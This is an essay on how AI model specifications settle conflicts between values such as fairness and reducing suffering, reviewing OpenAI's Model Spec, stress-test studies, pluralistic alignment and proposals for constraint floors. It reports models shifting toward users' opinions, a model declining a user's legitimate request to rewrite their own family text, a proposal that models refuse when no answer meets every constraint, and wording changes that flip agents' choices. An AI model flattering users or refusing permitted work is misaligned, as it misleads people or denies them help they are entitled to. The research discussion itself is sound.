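A root rule on fairness requires the model to apply the same standards to similar cases, such as giving the same mark to identical proofs by Mike and Maria. The rule requires equal treatment, which is narrower than equality of outcomes. A policy that leaves country patients in more pain because nurses lose time travelling does not obviously break the rule.

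When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. That is sensible when the alternative is to write something dangerous, but it would be a poor rule for the nurses, because doing nothing preserves whatever arrangement already exists.

OpenAI asks models to use judgment in grey areas. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes lists of considerations that a model should balance, such as avoiding irreversible actions while still finishing the task quickly. It also gives an example of a conflict between values that the text settles. A model should be warm and polite, but it should not tell white lies that go against the user's interests.

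OpenAI argues that even a very intelligent model needs such rules, because intelligence alone can't show which trade-offs to make between values, and because people need a public text to argue about. This seems right for the nurses. The manager already knows how many hours of pain each policy causes, and a better calculation wouldn't settle how much the gap matters.

### Where the text runs out

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts that specifications fail to resolve. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values, and versions in which the user leaned strongly towards one of them. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the main analysis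 used about 300,000 of them.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers used AI models to score each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, or about 73 per cent. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000, or about 23 per cent.

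Those rates would be much too high for ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. Companies also train their models on different documents, so a disagreement between a Google model and an OpenAI model doesn't necessarily mean that either company's document has a gap.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Three AI judges decided by majority whether each answer complied. All five models broke the specification in 1.1 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1 per cent of 1,000 scenarios where their answers differed strongly. If models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may allow no acceptable answer. In some scenarios, helping the user seemed to break a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

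The models could also all have misread a clear rule, and the researchers counted answers that the judges found ambiguous as failures. Each pair of judges reached the same verdict on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. In one scenario, the model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One judge accepted this as reasonable pushback against a request that was not in the user's interest, while another thought that users were entitled to have their own text rewritten, and both could support their view with a passage in the specification.

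A scenario about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions comes closest to a conflict over equality. One model emphasised social equity and another the market, and the judges found that both had broken the rules on objectivity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer may not exist in such cases. Models from the same company tended to share priorities on most values. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, for example, and OpenAI's favoured efficiency. The pattern was much less clear for social equity and justice.

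OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since then and has been retiring the models tested, so the percentages describe the situation in 2025. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the document, and OpenAI reports that newer models follow it better. But even a model that follows it more closely gets no guidance from it on questions it doesn't address.

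### Publishing one combined rule

One option is to survey people, combine their weights and publish the result. The specification might have the model add 50 hours to a policy's total for every hour of difference between city and country patients, and recommend the policy with the lower score. Every manager would get the same answer, and patients could check the arithmetic and object to the 50-hour weight. Combining people's weights would also partly cancel out random errors in their judgments.

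No major developer is known to have published such a number, but OpenAI has consulted the public on its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed, and lists improvements based on this input in the September 2025 revision.

OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, so this was a consultation rather than a vote. Broad agreement on principles can also hide differences in how people weigh them. Everyone in a survey might agree that a model should reduce suffering and treat people fairly, but split evenly on the nurses' case.

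Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers shouldn't aim for combined preferences at all. People share systematic misconceptions, and they tend to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them even when it should correct them. Averaging can't remove an error that most people make. If the public underestimates how much pain rural patients are in, surveying 10,000 people instead of 100 won't correct the error.

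A defender of the combined rule can answer by giving respondents accurate figures first. But the result would still depend on how the developer combined people's weights, so an honest developer would have to publish that method in the specification, as well as whom it asked and how.

### Keeping several answers

An AI specification that sets a single rule overrides everyone who disagrees with that rule. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) proposed three ways for a model to reflect a range of values instead, an aim they called pluralistic alignment. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) summarises them. Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts a particular set of values on request. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the spread of views in a population, so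 if 60 per cent of people prefer C, the model recommends C 60 per cent of the time.

All three approaches preserve minority views, and each suits some tasks. A student writing an essay about the nurses needs to see the range of answers, and a researcher simulating public opinion needs the right proportions. The approaches are harder to use when a model has to make or recommend a decision. A range of answers does not help the manager decide, and steering lets the manager choose the values even though the patients will be the ones in pain.

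A model that matches the spread of people's views makes its decision by lottery. In the hospital example, the three judges, Dora, Emil and Fay, all had reason to prefer the compromise Q to drawing lots between their favourites. A model that chose among those favourites at random would therefore serve each of them worse than one that looked for an option they could all accept.

Vishwarupe and colleagues worry instead that a model can look pluralistic overall while agreeing with whoever is talking to it. Suppose 60 managers favour C and 40 favour E, and the model tells each of them that they are right. Its answers match the managers' views perfectly, but nobody hears an argument for the other side. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o on contested questions, both models tended to shift towards the user's opinion, and they scored poorly on whether they had a good reason to change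 position. The researchers acknowledge that someone has to decide what counts as a good reason, so the score itself depends on a contestable judgment.

Developers who want to keep several answers would need separate clauses for advice and action. The advice clause could require the model to explain both policies, even to a manager who has already chosen one. The action clause would have to specify whose values the model follows when it draws up the rota itself.

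### Setting a floor

Kazeev and Phan accept that people can reasonably weigh many values differently, but they want limits that nobody's preferences can override. They propose that a model should solve the user's problem as competently as possible while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Developers would not trade accuracy, honesty or lawfulness for competence. If no helpful answer satisfies all three, the model should refuse.

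Honesty is an example of why they want constraints rather than weights. Patients may follow a treatment more faithfully if a model exaggerates its benefits, so a model trained only to get good results would learn to lie to patients for their own good. An honesty constraint forbids such lies, however much they would help. Under the same constraint, a model may recommend policy C, but it may not win support for the policy by misreporting how much pain country patients would suffer.

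This floor protects the debate but doesn't settle it, because both C and E can satisfy it. A developer could add a floor that limits suffering directly. In the hospital example, the judges chose by majority vote between P (6, 0 and 0 minutes of pain for the three patients), Q (4, 2 and 1) and R (3, 3 and 3), and P won. If no patient may suffer for more than 5 minutes, P is ruled out and Q beats R by two votes to one. If the limit is 3 minutes, only R remains and no vote is needed.

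So the height of the floor can matter more than the rule for choosing above it, and people who weigh values differently will want different heights. Fay would be happy with 3 minutes, while Dora would want no limit below 6. A floor is easiest to defend where people with very different weights would all accept it, as most would accept a ban on torture. The higher the floor, the more it simply applies one side's weights.

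Kazeev and Phan run into a version of this problem. They admit that absolute honesty is unrealistic, because users would abandon an assistant that refused to write a sales pitch. They settle for a standard of integrity higher than the surrounding society's, which they would tighten as institutions allow. They argue that the direction of the standard is objective even if its strictness is a compromise. But someone still has to choose how strict it is, and that choice will favour some people's values over others'.

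### Handing the choice back to people

If the problem is that people disagree, a model could describe the disagreement and let them resolve it. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to state the limits of any view they express, point out conflicts between values instead of hiding them, and change position only for reasons. In the nurses' case, a model might explain that E adds 200 hours of pain a day to close a four-hour gap between city and country patients, and ask who has the authority to decide whether that is worth it.

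LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that calling a system aligned requires specifying for whom, to what degree and at what cost. A model could follow the manager's wishes perfectly and still be misaligned with the patients. In predictive policing, the people most affected by a system's errors have the least opportunity to correct them. LaCroix concludes that the people a system affects need institutions through which they can contest its objectives, and that better engineering can't replace them.

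This approach has drawbacks. If an AI agent is dealing with a chemical leak, people may have no time to deliberate, and waiting for their approval also has consequences. The model's wording may also influence the choice it leaves to people, as the labels did in the Trade-Off Game. A model that called E "the fair policy" could push a manager towards it while appearing to leave the decision open.

If an AI hands the choice back to people, they still need a rule for making it. A hospital board that disagrees about the nurses will probably vote, and voting has the problems already described. The advantage of leaving the choice to the board is that it can hear from patients, give reasons and be replaced.

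Such a specification would list the kinds of decision that a model must refer to people, and specify what happens while they deliberate. OpenAI's text partly does this by requiring an AI agent to work within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers acceptable side effects and, where relevant, how to trade them off. But the patients have no part in that agreement.

### Refusing to fix the weights

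Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification can keep an increasingly capable and autonomous system aligned. The argument combines three claims. Facts about what people choose can't establish what they ought to choose. Some values, as Berlin held, have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. And AI systems change the world in ways that change what the words in a specification mean. For example, a developer might define transparency as giving clear explanations. Once a model can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, that definition no longer captures what the developer wanted.

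Spizzirri applies the second claim to written principles as well as to numbers. A model instructed to be helpful and harmless must still decide which comes first when the two conflict. Developers can put off weighting the values by keeping them separate and discarding any option that is worse than another on every value. This would eliminate C in favour of C+, the version with a telephone service, which has less pain and a smaller gap. But C+ and E would both remain, and choosing between them requires a hidden weight, an arbitrary pick or a human decision.

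This is a good argument against calling any number correct, but a weaker one against using a number, because some weights can be unreasonable even if none is correct. Suppose a third policy leaves every patient in pain for six hours a day. It helps nobody and makes city patients much worse off than under C, but anyone who counts each hour of gap as more than 100 hours of pain must prefer it. A person could reject all weights above 100 and still deny that any lower weight is correct.

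Keeping a specification open to revision doesn't solve the problem on the day of the decision either. Spizzirri objects only to specifications that are no longer updated in response to what happens in use, and accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for limited, supervised tools. But even if people revise a specification every month, it still has to give the manager an answer this month, by one of the same three routes. Revision lets people correct that answer later, which is valuable whether or not the values share a scale.

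OpenAI revises its document in response to feedback and experience, but it requires each model to follow the version it was trained on and ignore any later one. Someone persuaded by Spizzirri would want the specification to include a review date, a record of cases where it worked badly and a way for outsiders to have a clause reconsidered.

### Errors, lasting differences and responses to context

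Behind these proposals is a disagreement about why people's weights differ. If the differences are errors, combining many judgments should bring the result closer to the truth. If they are legitimate, combining them gets rid of something worth keeping. And if people are responding to context, a single number is wrong even for one person. The specification would have to look different in each case:

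| Why people's weights differ | What a clause on the nurses might require |
| --- | --- |
| Error | Give people accurate figures, ask each question several times in different words, and use the median weight |
| Legitimate difference | Set out both policies and refer the choice to a body that patients can challenge |
| Response to context | State which facts change the weight, such as how severe the pain is or whether one area has gone without nurses before |

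The experiments on people suggest that all three happen, but statistics can't fully separate errors from legitimate differences, because a person can hold a prejudice for decades or change an answer overnight for a good reason. Kazeev and Phan would call some lasting differences mistakes, while Spizzirri would say that questions like the one about the nurses have no correct weight.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran an experiment that distinguishes between similar patterns in AI models. They put nine models in charge of three simulated tasks: dealing with a chemical leak, deciding whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and answering a question about a financial company's data policy. Each dilemma had five equivalent wordings and five levels of stakes, and the researchers ran every combination 100 times per model.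 They treated neither choice as correct because they were testing only whether the models chose consistently.

Changing the wording, which should have made no difference, shifted how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. The largest shift was more than 50 points for eight of the nine models. Changing the stakes often had a sensible effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it cost very little more, and 2 per cent when it would have taken half the customer's monthly pension. Models also differed consistently from one another. On the data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always gave the customer the details, while Kimi K2.6 withheld them, as the company preferred, 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

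Libert and colleagues conclude that alignment does not yet meaningfully apply to AI agents. Three scripted dilemmas are too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since the models often responded to the stakes in an orderly way. But the effect of wording is a serious problem for all five proposals. A developer could settle on a weight for equality, a floor or a rule for consulting patients, and the model might apply it to one request but ignore it when a manager phrased the same request differently.

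Their scoring also favours one side of the dispute. A model's decisiveness score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is how often it takes the action, so the score falls as its choices approach an even split. A model that copied a population divided two to one would score only 0.11 out of 1, even though distributional pluralism requires that behaviour. Before testing a model for consistency, its developer therefore has to decide whether the specification requires one answer or a faithful picture of people's disagreement.
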